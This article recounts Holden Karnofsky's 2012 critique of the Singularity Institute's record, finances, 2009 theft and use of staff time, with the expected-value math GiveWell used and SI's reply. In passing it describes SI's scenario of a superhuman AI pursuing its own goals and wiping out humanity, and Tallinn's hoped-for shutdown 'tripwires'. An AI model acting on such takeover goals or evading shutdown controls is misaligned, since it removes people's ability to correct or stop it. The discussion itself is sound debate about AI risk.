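# Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute as an organization

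## The Singularity Institute and GiveWell before May 2012

The Singularity Institute (SI) was a small American nonprofit, founded in 2000, that worked to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than any human. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that advises donors where to give, based on published evidence. On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained on the discussion site LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend SI. About half of his post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), disputes SI's arguments about AI. The other half concerns SI as an organization: its record, backers, financial controls and how its staff spent their time. SI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Documents from before 2012 often use SIAI, for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

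### The Institute's aims, work and money

According to Karnofsky's summary, SI believed there was a chance that within 20 to 100 years someone would build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. Such a machine would probably have a utility function, a score for outcomes that it tries to maximize, and people would be unable to stop it. Because the things humans value are a tiny part of what a machine could pursue, the AGI would pursue something else and in effect wipe out humanity unless its designers took great care. SI used the term Friendly AI for a superhuman AI whose goals are compatible with what humans want. Its staff hoped either to build one or to work out the theory and pass it to whoever was going to build the first AGI.

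In early 2011 SI was a long way from building anything. The fullest account of its daily work is Karnofsky's notes from an interview that February. Eliezer Yudkowsky, SI's co-founder and best-known writer, was turning the Sequences, his series of online essays on rationality, into two books for general readers. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get SI's ideas into academic publications, partly for the prestige. Two research fellows were preparing material for an AGI conference at Google. Jasen Murray ran the Fellows programme, which brought promising people to live and work with SI for a few months. The group there at the time was trying to model friendliness and was also thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilizations. Michael Vassar, SI's president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the muddled literature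 on subjects such as nutrition. He thought the panel would be useful in itself and would also show that people can be skilled at making sense of the world. SI also held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which made a little money.

The theoretical work was mainly about how to build a program that can keep rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal.

Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. The Fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Together these came to roughly $406,000 a year, out of total spending that the staff put at around $500,000. Over the previous year SI had taken in $500,000 to $700,000. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half. The staff gave these estimates in conversation, and Willey later supplied one exact figure,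 gross receipts of $631,794 for 2009. The staff said they had no immediate plans for using substantially more money, though they liked to keep a slight surplus in case they found a good person to hire. They said a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but only once the groundwork and the right team existed.

### Why GiveWell had not reviewed SI

GiveWell's usual method excluded groups like SI. GiveWell looked for charities that could take unrestricted donations and, by its own description, concentrated on those whose interventions had already proved cost-effective. It chose its fields in advance, mainly international aid, and ruled out charities that worked in others. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) described a second restriction, the problem of "room for more funding". GiveWell could not predict how much money a recommendation would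 bring in, so it had to find charities that could use almost any sum well. SI worked outside the chosen fields, and its staff could not say what they would do with a larger budget.

GiveWell Labs, which Karnofsky announced on 8 September 2011, removed both restrictions. This new arm of GiveWell was open to any giving opportunity in any sector. It took about a quarter of the research time, and donors had committed at least $1 million to it before it picked a project. It was partly meant to serve large donors. Karnofsky (2011) observed in *Why GiveWell Labs?* that people who give more than $1 million a year generally want to fund whole projects, and GiveWell had nothing to offer them. He admitted that the more kinds of project an evaluator considers, the harder it is to judge them all by consistent principles rather than whim. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, which now operates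 as Coefficient Giving.

After the change, GiveWell could no longer decline to review SI as outside its scope, but a review would have to look at different evidence. When a charity hands out mosquito nets, an evaluator can check whether nets have cut malaria elsewhere. SI was not repeating anything that had worked before, so Karnofsky said in 2012 that he had to put heavy weight on his impression of SI's people and their general competence.

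### Karnofsky's first doubts

Karnofsky's opinion of SI changed much less in these years than GiveWell's scope did. In June 2010 he wrote in a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think SI was a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to learn more and said he might change his mind in either direction. At the time, he knew the subject from two blogs and from talking with Vassar.

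In the comments, Paul Crowley asked Karnofsky how any charity for people alive today could compete with one that achieved even a small reduction in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. Karnofsky accepted the comparison, taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential-risk charities. He had discussed many proposals and found none whose expected effect on human survival was more than negligible. He added that he thought projects that produce something tangible in the short or medium term were more likely to succeed because they run into reality checks.

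Karnofsky thought that giving to SI would mean falling for what its own circle called Pascal's mugging, the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should decide what one does. He was willing to act on small probabilities, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no figure he trusted for SI. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied that one can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some floor. For example, nobody knows how the copper market will do in 30 years, but the odds that it does very well are surely at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably put SI's chance of success above any floor at all. This is hard to defend as an estimate, and he half conceded that when he said that anyone who did put the chance above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion,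 which made the disagreement depend once more on how good SI was.

### The interview of February 2011

SI's staff were not asking for new donors, so in the interview Karnofsky asked what GiveWell should tell the existing ones. He described two possible ratings, "hold", meaning that existing donors should continue but nobody else should start, and "sell", meaning that nobody should give. He did not settle on either. He told the staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that Unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but said that the people he thought best placed to judge SI's work mostly ignored it or disagreed with it for the same reasons he did. The staff replied by naming Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to SI's ideas, had found none, and had become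 a donor.

Karnofsky also wanted SI to show achievements that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as patents, commercially viable innovations and publications. He discounted the publications SI already had because they were in philosophy. He allowed that such achievements weren't strictly necessary for building a Friendly AI, but he wanted them as evidence. If SI's people really had rare insight and unusual general rationality (skill at forming true beliefs and making good decisions across all subjects), he argued, they ought to be able to turn it into something an outsider could recognize, and trying to do so would hold them accountable to something other than their own intuitions.

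The staff accepted part of this. They said they were already pushing for journal publications and had little to show so far because they had changed course so often. Yudkowsky, for instance, had been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, before he decided it was the wrong problem. They disagreed with Karnofsky about patents and products because SI's mission was to see Friendly AI built before unfriendly AI, and publishing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could work directly against that. Karnofsky suggested harmless fields such as speech recognition and translation software, where success would bring money and prestige as well as serve as a test. The staff were not persuaded, though they said they might change their minds.

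The staff's worry about publication was reasonable given their beliefs, but it left outsiders unable to tell whether the team was withholding discoveries or had none. In the LessWrong discussion *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI* (2011), one reader said that one reason they had hardly donated was that the secrecy, though understandable, meant nobody could know what a donation achieved. Another complained that SI's answer to Karnofsky's main point was essentially "we're working on it".

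### The conversation with Tallinn

Karnofsky had said his best next step would be to talk to Tallinn, and on 10 May 2011 they spoke by phone, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, the first question was whether SI had produced any paper or tool likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he had limited knowledge of SI's research. He valued SI above all for pointing out the problem, and he would have liked it to build safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that shut an AI down when it behaves in ways its makers don't expect. He thought SI had enough money for what it was doing.

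Karnofsky compared building such tools so early to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn put the probability of death by AGI in double digits, and compared himself to a man with a terminal disease, for whom even a badly timed search for a cure is much better than waiting. In this analogy, asking SI for commercial products was like asking that the cure also be good for something else. Tallinn had also talked of defusing a bomb, but Amodei thought there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what SI imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

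The conversation gave Karnofsky little he could use as an endorsement of SI. Tallinn, a programmer for most of his life, vouched that SI's people were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems, but he did not name any of their results. Most of the emails that followed discussed an AI that only calculates and reports, much as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. This idea became a central argument of the 2012 post. In a summary that a LessWrong user reposted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), Karnofsky wrote that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy (for example, how to act on low probabilities) and about how people would be likely to use such an AI.

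### The quarrel over the interview

In December 2011 SI asked its supporters for $100,000 towards a new website, research papers and a bigger Summit, according to the *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* page. Louie Helm, SI's director of development, repeated the appeal on LessWrong in Louie (2011), *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. The post listed the year's work, which included a New York Summit with more than 900 people, a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp, three book chapters and four other papers. One reader advised donors to look at the February interview first, and another thought it a bad sign that SI had no immediate plans for new money at the time of that interview.

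Luke Muehlhauser, by then SI's executive director, replied that Murray's answers had been "problematic" and did not represent SI's positions well. He added that SI had since published a strategic plan and that its fundraising page listed what the money was for. Helm wrote that calling it an interview with SI was "a complete lie", because Murray merely ran a student summer programme. He compared it to questioning a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. In a second comment, he said that Karnofsky himself had picked Murray, because both came from New York, and that probably no one in SI's leadership had seen the notes before publication.

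Karnofsky replied that he had written to Vassar, SI's president, to ask whom he should meet, and Vassar had arranged for him to meet Murray. Justin Shovelain and an SI donor had also been in the room. Murray had commented on the notes and asked Karnofsky to check them with Willey and Vassar, who both sent corrections that Karnofsky included. He offered to hold a new discussion of SI's funding needs and to publish the notes. Helm thanked him and admitted that he had been "uninformed about all those details". Shulman, who worked at SI, wrote that he had found Karnofsky's description of the interview fine even without the explanation.

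So the charge of misrepresentation fails. Muehlhauser's milder complaint, that the interview was out of date, has more merit, because SI had published a plan in the meantime. Yet on 6 January 2012, in a new comment under his 2010 post, Karnofsky wrote that he still endorsed all three of its points. He said SI's representatives had since implied that they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining this to him in detail.

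### New leadership and the 2012 post

The people who defended SI in that thread were new to their jobs. Helm had become director of development in September 2011, and Muehlhauser had joined as a research fellow the same month, as he recalled in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He became executive director in November, with no management experience by his own account, and began overhauling how SI was run. SI's leadership had therefore been in place for about six months when Karnofsky published his critique. Karnofsky knew this and had a generally good impression of the new leaders, but he judged SI by its past record because they had been there too briefly for him to judge them by their own.

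The post opened with three objections to SI's case about AI. Karnofsky argued that an AGI built to maximize a supposedly Friendly utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous, because its makers would be staking everything on an untested theory. He also argued that SI neglected the difference between an "agent", which acts on its calculations, and a "tool", which only shows them to a user. His third objection was that SI's scenario depended on so many specific assumptions that it was very unlikely. He then asked whether SI was the kind of organization donors should bet on, and gave six criticisms, ranging from weak arguments to a theft in 2009. Shorter sections discussed the claim that even a slim chance of success justifies a donation, and what donors who care about existential risk could do with their money instead.

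GiveWell as a whole supported the decision not to recommend SI, but Karnofsky asked readers to attribute the specific arguments to him alone. He hoped for one of three results: someone would produce arguments that changed his mind, in which case he would probably try to raise money for SI; SI would accept the criticism and improve; or SI would not do so, and its supporters would donate elsewhere.

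## Karnofsky's case against funding the Institute

A donor who could not compare SI's work with earlier successes had to judge the people doing it. Karnofsky knew that publishing such a judgment might look personal. GiveWell had mostly avoided this problem by putting more effort into the charities it recommended than into others. Karnofsky published his judgment anyway because he thought SI's staff and supporters would rather hear his full opinion than a softened one, and he meant this as high praise. He used only information that SI had made public.

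Karnofsky also thought that doubts about an organization could be reason enough not to fund it. People estimate a project's chances by comparing it with organizations they have heard of, which are mostly the effective ones. This survivorship bias makes an unproven group look more likely to succeed than it is. He would therefore have been extremely wary of funding a group that seemed badly suited to its task, even if he had fully accepted its mission and had known of nobody else pursuing it.

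### Arguments, endorsements and outside tests

Karnofsky began with the weakness of SI's public arguments. He had read a very large share of SI's published work and talked at length with its supporters, but had found no clear reply to any of his three objections about AI. For a long time he attributed this to his own ignorance. On the difference between tools and agents, for example, people referred him to a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon as the clearest recent statement of SI's position. That paper mentioned a machine that only answers questions and cited another paper on its dangers. As Karnofsky read it, the second paper assumed that the machine would be an agent locked in a box, which was what he was questioning.

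Raising awareness of AI risk was one of SI's major goals, so Karnofsky took its lack of clear and compelling arguments as evidence against its competence. This inference holds even if SI's staff had good answers in private, because they had failed to publish them. It is weaker if his objections were poor, since nobody can answer every mistaken objection in advance.

Karnofsky reasoned that if SI had argued well for such momentous claims, it should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting rapid technological progress. He had not seen either man publicly agree with SI's specific views, and after watching both speak at Singularity Summits, he suspected that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to think that faster innovation in general was good, which is hard to reconcile with SI's belief that AGI will be catastrophic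 by default and that nobody else is paying enough attention. Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions, without a special theory of Friendliness. Karnofsky agreed with what he had heard from both men, and thought they might be supporting SI for the sake of the Summit or to raise interest in ambitious technology.

Karnofsky based all this on his interpretation of conference talks. He also left out Tallinn, who had explained his support for SI to Karnofsky at length a year earlier. Including Tallinn would have weakened Karnofsky's point but not refuted it, because Tallinn had not vouched for any of SI's results.

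Karnofsky also criticized SI for resisting feedback loops, meaning outside results that show whether an organization's work is any good. A company that makes something useless soon runs out of customers, but a charity can carry on for years if its donors are happy. Karnofsky considered this lack of feedback one of the main obstacles to achieving anything as a nonprofit. He thought SI needed feedback more than most, because it hoped to develop both AI and a theory of Friendliness before anyone else developed AI, and because it believed its people had unusual insight into rationality.

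Karnofsky had asked for outside tests in the 2011 interview and still wanted them 15 months later. SI had since released a strategic plan and monthly updates, which he welcomed, but their goals were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. He had seen no admission that SI's achievements fell short and no explanation of what would change. SI also seemed to him to put little effort into engaging its critics compared with the effort it put into engaging people naturally drawn to its views.

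His first objection to SI's plans for AI was based on the same idea, because he thought complex plans usually fail without feedback. If a Friendly AGI allowed no trial run, its builders would need extraordinarily good judgment, and donors could only find out whether they had it by seeing their judgment tested on something else.

### General rationality and the use of staff time

Much of what SI's staff and supporters said implied that they were better at general rationality than other people, and SI was setting up a separate group to train others in it. Karnofsky knew of no compelling evidence that they were better. Supporters had offered the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, as evidence. Karnofsky had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he argued that writing about rationality did not show skill at it, just as enjoyable and plausible essays on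 what makes a good basketball player would not show that their author could play. He sometimes suspected that admirers credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality because the essays seemed smart, without checking how much in them was new or useful.

For a better test, Karnofsky borrowed a standard from Yudkowsky. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) discusses a puzzle in which a being that can predict people's choices puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave behind a second box holding $1,000. Most decision theorists say that taking both boxes is rational, although the people who take only the closed box end up richer. Yudkowsky replied that rational agents should win, and he warned against defining the winner as anyone other than the agent "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". Karnofsky quoted the warning with "rationalist"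 in place of "winner". By that standard, he expected superior rationality to show up as successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power, and SI's circle did not seem to him particularly impressive on any of these.

The standard fits the puzzle better than it fits real life. Every player in the puzzle faces the same offer, so their winnings depend only on their choice. Real people start with different advantages and want different things, and someone who spends ten years on an unpopular problem may have little to show for it however well they reason. But SI also proposed to train other people, and it is fair to ask anyone who teaches good decision-making what their own decisions have achieved.

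Karnofsky thought that SI's overconfidence in its own rationality was already doing damage. When others rejected SI's arguments, its people often seemed to conclude that those others were less rational, instead of sharpening or re-examining the arguments. He thought they favored people who shared their preconceptions, both in hiring and in deciding whose feedback to take seriously, and that they trusted their untested theories too much.

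Karnofsky also wrote that SI's staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than its goals of building a Friendly AI or working out the theory. SI published little for its size. Its core staff seemed more occupied with LessWrong posts and rationality training, and under its strategic plan, Yudkowsky would write popular books. As far as Karnofsky could see, this work neither advanced the theory nor reached the people most likely to matter in building an AGI.

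Karnofsky could think of one justification for SI's rationality outreach, that making people more rational in general would eventually bring SI more and better support. But that defense makes the belief in SI's superior rationality far more important. A research group that overrates its own judgment might still prove good theorems, which outsiders could check, but a group whose main product is better judgment has little to offer if its own judgment is ordinary. So if outreach was SI's real work, SI most needed to test whether its people were unusually rational, and Karnofsky saw no sign that it was doing so.

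The argument has a gap, because a well-written book can draw talented people to a cause even if its author reasons no better than anyone else. SI's outreach could therefore have succeeded as movement-building (attracting people and money to a cause) whether or not SI was right about its own rationality.

### The theft

In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from SI, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky thought that a theft so large relative to the budget should not happen in such a small organization, and that it pointed to a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. He was also bothered that he had seen no satisfactory public statement from SI about the theft and the status of the case, though he accepted that SI might have to leave out some details.

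The theft is the hardest item on Karnofsky's list to dispute, since nobody needs a view about AI or rationality to see that it was bad. But it also has the least bearing on whether SI could do research, and it happened well before Muehlhauser took over.

Members of SI's own community disagreed about the six criticisms. In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong repost of this half of the essay, one reader wrote that most of the points had long been "bubbling beneath the surface" there and doubted that they would persuade anyone. Another replied that they had often heard on the site that SI was a good place to give, and that Karnofsky had greatly persuaded them.

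### Why a small chance was not enough

Supporters often told Karnofsky that SI's goal was important enough to justify a donation even if its arguments were weak, its staff were less capable than one would like and its chance of success was tiny. He had already rejected this argument as Pascal's mugging when he interviewed SI's staff in February 2011, and later that year he explained his reasons mathematically in two posts on GiveWell's blog.

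In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that donors who rank charities by a rough calculation of expected value are in effect choosing a restaurant with three online reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second restaurant more. Karnofsky preferred the method of BeerAdvocate, a site that scores each beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

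A donor can treat charities the same way. The donor starts with a prior, a belief about how much good donations usually do, and receives an estimate for one charity, with some margin of error. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, combines the two and gives more weight to the more precise one. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the updated estimate is their average, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request.

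Suppose the prior has a mean of 0, which represents the average charity, and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates the value of a donation at 10. If the error in that estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, the prior and the estimate get equal weight, and the donor should expect 5. If the error instead has a standard deviation of 10, the true value could easily be 0 or 20. The error's variance is then 100, so the estimate gets one hundredth of the prior's weight, and the donor should expect 10/101, or about 0.1. In general, an estimate of X whose error has a standard deviation of X shrinks to X/(X² + 1).

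On this model, a bigger promise is worth less. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to about 0.01. Karnofsky's opponents would instead assign a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and count the remaining 0.01% of the promised value, which grows without limit as the promise grows. He thought his own result was closer to common sense, since a stranger who threatens to harm one person unless you pay $10 is more believable than one who threatens to harm a hundred.

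More evidence reduces the discount. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, published that November, Karnofsky considered a donor who has several independent, equally rough estimates that agree. With one estimate of 10, the donor expects about 0.1; with two, about 0.2; and with a hundred, 5. He concluded that when information is poor, donors should examine a charity from as many angles as possible and not rely on a single calculation. His demands on SI fit this reasoning, since a commercial product or a strong endorsement would have been evidence independent of SI's own account of its prospects.

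The size of the discount depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. In the comments on the November post, Carl Shulman pointed out that it puts the odds of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the mean at one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones, and a donor with such a prior could not believe this whatever the evidence. Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable. He expected his conclusions to hold under any reasonable prior in which the probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, but said he had not proved this.

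Steven Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply that MIRI funded, showed that a prior can meet that condition and still let ordinary evidence favor more ambitious charities. Under the normal prior, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0, so only overwhelming evidence could make it believable. Kaas also tried a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much less rare. In his example, one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. This meets Karnofsky's condition, because the impact is 100 times larger and the probability 1,000 times smaller. But before any evidence, the expected value of the more ambitious charities is only about ten times lower, a gap that ordinary evidence can close. If the probability instead falls more slowly than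 the impact rises, the largest promises dominate and Pascal's mugging returns.

Toby Ord, a co-founder of the charity Giving What We Can, questioned a different assumption, that the error grows in proportion to the estimate. He suggested that it might grow only with the square root of X. The adjusted value would then be X/(X + 1), which never falls as X grows. Karnofsky replied that a rough estimate should be about equally likely to be worthless whatever its size, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate.

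The model gives a good reason to distrust a rough estimate supported only by the size of the stakes. It can show that SI was a bad investment only with a prior that many people would reject. Karnofsky's case did not depend on showing this, because SI's leading figures also rejected the argument from tiny chances. In the 2011 interview, the staff had told him that others might invoke Pascal's mugging on SI's behalf but that they did not. Both sides therefore accepted that SI had to be a capable organization with good arguments.

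### What donors should do instead

Karnofsky advised donors to stop giving to SI for the time being, which he thought would serve SI's mission better than giving. He believed that SI's approach to Friendly AI would, if it had any effect, make a catastrophe more likely. He also thought that a group has less reason to improve if it keeps receiving money whatever it does, and that this was reason enough on its own to withhold donations.

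Karnofsky considered existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned for GiveWell Labs to investigate it. But he did not think donors who care about a cause should fund an organization just because it is the only one working on it. They could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which donors recommend grants later, and say publicly that it was meant for groups that reduce existential risk. One person could set up a fund with "existential risk" in its name on behalf of several donors. The money would remain committed to the cause, and SI or a new group could still earn it.

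SI was small and had just begun to reform, and a sharp loss of income under the plan might have driven away the people carrying out the reforms. Karnofsky did not discuss this risk. He did not, however, say that SI should have no money. He found the case for some funding stronger than the case for as much as SI already had, but gave no figure. This advice, like the rest of the argument, was his own, not GiveWell's.

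### What would change his mind

Karnofsky admired the people he was criticizing for their sincere wish to help the world as much as they could, and he liked that they cared more about being right than about being conventional or polite. He regarded Muehlhauser and Helm as a step forward because of their interest in transparency and in testing their own rationality, and he said he would not be surprised to see some improvement in the coming years. Muehlhauser had read a draft of the critique and agreed with much of it, which Karnofsky counted significantly in SI's favor.

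Karnofsky said that more impressive achievements or endorsements could change his view of SI. Clear public statements from Thiel and Kurzweil supporting SI's arguments and Friendliness theory would change his view somewhat. But he was unlikely to think well of SI's work until SI either clearly answered his three objections about AI or changed its positions.

Karnofsky promised to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words that SI marked as its authorized reply. SI had to clear the material for publication, and its executive director or a majority of its board had to endorse it explicitly. The reply could include reader comments or work that SI had already published. He did not promise to read the other comments on his post, because so many people could write one in a few minutes. Because a poor reply could lower his opinion of SI, its leaders would have a reason to choose the material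 carefully. After 50,000 words he might change his mind, agree to read more or stop. He added that he had already read most of the Sequences and had found little in them that bore on his arguments.

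## The Institute's reply and Karnofsky's answer

Muehlhauser conceded much of the case against SI before Karnofsky published it. After seeing a draft, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered clearly in SI's writing. SI's authorized response used only 13,940 of the 50,000 words Karnofsky had offered to read. It had three parts: a long comment by Muehlhauser in May 2012 on how SI was changing, a reply by Yudkowsky on tool AI (a separate dispute about AI design), and Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (July 2012), which answered the critique point by point.

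### What SI conceded

Muehlhauser's May comment, posted under Karnofsky's critique, compared SI before September 2011 with SI eight months later. The old SI had no strategic plan, a broken donor database or none at all, and very few peer-reviewed papers. It ignored its accountant's recommendations, hardly tracked what its major projects cost, and watched its bank accounts so loosely that nobody noticed the theft until the money was gone. By May 2012 SI had a board-approved strategic plan, a working donor database, spreadsheets of project costs, and three or four people who regularly checked the accounts. It was still looking for a good bookkeeper. Muehlhauser expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. He judged that SI was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

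Karnofsky had already said that such goals were too basic to measure SI by. Wei Dai, a regular on LessWrong, warned Muehlhauser that outsiders might conclude that for SI, "not being completely incompetent is worth bragging about". Muehlhauser answered that he was embarrassed by SI's past, not proud of the list. Another reader defended him, arguing that a list of things already fixed is at least some evidence of intent, unlike a promise to improve, which anyone can make.

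Yudkowsky added that SI could not have made the improvements with the money it had in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that many of the changes had cost very little and that others had cost less than things SI had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. He had simply read what experts recommended, asked people who had solved the same problems, and followed their advice. Several of the fixes came from a *For Dummies* guide to running nonprofits. When he phoned SI's advisors, most said that nobody from SI had asked for their advice before.

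Yudkowsky then clarified that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". He said that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and that SI had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving. In July he added that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, which he called a different skill from finding the right mathematical problems to solve.

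Yudkowsky's distinction is fair, since a poor manager can be a good mathematician. But by his account, donors had kept SI alive through years in which nobody could run it. That is a clear case of the missing feedback Karnofsky had warned about. One commenter recalled offering to help SI directly and being told they were "too competent" to waste their time on it.

Readers disagreed about how much the mismanagement proved. One had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and two other nonprofits take years to make the same obvious-looking changes, and thought SI had been no worse than normal. Another argued that SI had ignored the experts and good introductory books on running a nonprofit, and so might also be neglecting the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

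### SI's account of the theft

In his July reply, Muehlhauser wrote that two former employees had stolen the money. Earlier in 2012 SI had won stipulated judgments (court judgments on terms that the parties have agreed) against both, requiring them to repay the full amount, and it had so far recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members and a treasurer who was neither on the staff nor on the board now checked the accounts regularly. In May he had dated the theft to 2010, but in July he gave 2009, as Karnofsky had, so 2009 is probably right.

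Muehlhauser argued in the comments that thefts of this size are more common than they appear, because donors punish charities that report them. He said he knew of one charity that had lost more than SI and told nobody. A participant in the board's discussion wrote that the board had expected to suffer for the disclosure but went ahead because it felt it owed donors honesty and had learned that a typical embezzler steals from many nonprofits before one of them goes to the authorities.

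SI deserves some credit for this, but one reader suspected that it had made the damage worse by disclosing only part of the story, leaving outsiders to guess what had happened and how SI had responded. Karnofsky had made much the same complaint.

A reader named RobertLumley said that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without an outside audit, which SI did not have. Muehlhauser replied that SI first needed a bookkeeper to put its books in order, and that California requires an audit only once a charity's donations reach $2 million a year. He invited anyone worried to earmark a donation for the purpose.

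### What SI disputed

Muehlhauser again conceded more than he denied about SI's arguments and endorsements. He agreed that SI often argued vaguely, and said that writing clear answers to hundreds of objections takes a lot of time and money. He also repeated Yudkowsky's point that many people think they know the one obvious solution to Friendly AI, but each has a different one in mind.

Muehlhauser called the lack of impressive endorsements "generally true" and said that, as far as he knew, SI had never tried very hard to get any. The best he could offer was the latest edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading introduction to the field, which gave three and a half pages to AI risk and Friendly AI and discussed Yudkowsky's work. This was real recognition from outside SI's circle that Karnofsky had not mentioned, but discussing an idea does not necessarily mean endorsing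 the organization that promotes it.

Muehlhauser rejected the demand for commercial products. He wrote that SI had often thought about what it could develop, but that most of the possibilities would have distracted it greatly from its mission. He agreed that SI should test itself where it could, but pointed out that forecasts about the next 30 years give no quick feedback. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on the same kind of long-range questions, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that it had many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards. His own example weakens his defense, because it shows that SI could have sought similar recognition without selling anything.

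The two men disagreed more sharply about whether worldly success is a test of rationality. Muehlhauser said it was not, because in cognitive science rationality predicts success only weakly, and only if other things are equal. He joked that people who want to succeed would do better to inherit a billion dollars. Karnofsky answered that he believed rationality strongly predicted success among people as privileged as SI's supporters. Muehlhauser pointed out that the research he relied on had studied privileged Westerners.

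One commenter thought they were talking about different things. Psychologists mostly test whether people avoid certain well-known biases, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence their guess at how many African countries are in the United Nations. The commenter argued that hardly anyone's life goes wrong because of such biases and that practical failings do far more harm, giving SI's argument over whether to read a basic guide to nonprofits as an example. If this is right, Muehlhauser described the research correctly, but it does not help SI much, because training people to do well on such tests will have little effect on their success. Muehlhauser admitted that SI's people, including him, had often overestimated their rationality, and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational" about building an organization.

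Muehlhauser thought Karnofsky's complaint about staff time was easy to answer. SI could not seriously begin to form a research team without at least a few million dollars a year and enough smart, altruistic supporters to include some "potential superhero mathematicians". It had lacked both until very recently, so it had concentrated on movement-building. Its main tools were LessWrong, the Singularity Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky that borrows J. K. Rowling's characters. The novel had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists around the world. The Summit had brought in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the singularity.

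This explanation is better than the one Karnofsky had imagined for SI, and it fits what the staff told him in 2011 about the cost of a Friendly AI project. Its weakness is that a group that waits to start its main work until it is big enough can wait indefinitely.

Several readers saw this problem. One asked how donors could know that they were not funding "a bunch of movement-building leading to no real progress". Muehlhauser sympathized. He had been lobbying since he joined SI for a series of essays on the open problems in Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky planned to start writing it in mid-August. Another reader, TheOtherDave, suggested that SI publish a detailed plan for the first six months of research and collect money for it in an escrow fund, which would return the donations if SI missed its fundraising target. Muehlhauser found the idea promising but estimated that it would take 40 to 100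 hours, and he had many other urgent things to do. Another reader asked what evidence he had for his claims about the Sequences, the novel and the Summit, but had received no answer after three weeks and two reminders.

Finally, Muehlhauser argued that reforming SI would be easier than replacing it. SI had already gathered donors, staff and attention. It had also learned how to run a charity whose cause sounds like science fiction, lies beyond most people's time horizons and has very few qualified recruits. He admitted that a new organization would start without SI's bad reputation, and said SI should probably close if someone launched a more effective group that was just as flexible.

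He added that reform "costs money and is not exciting to donors". In May he had stressed that many of the improvements cost little. Both statements can be true if SI made the cheap improvements first and still had expensive ones to make, such as preparing its books for an audit. But a shortage of money had not caused SI's worst failures.

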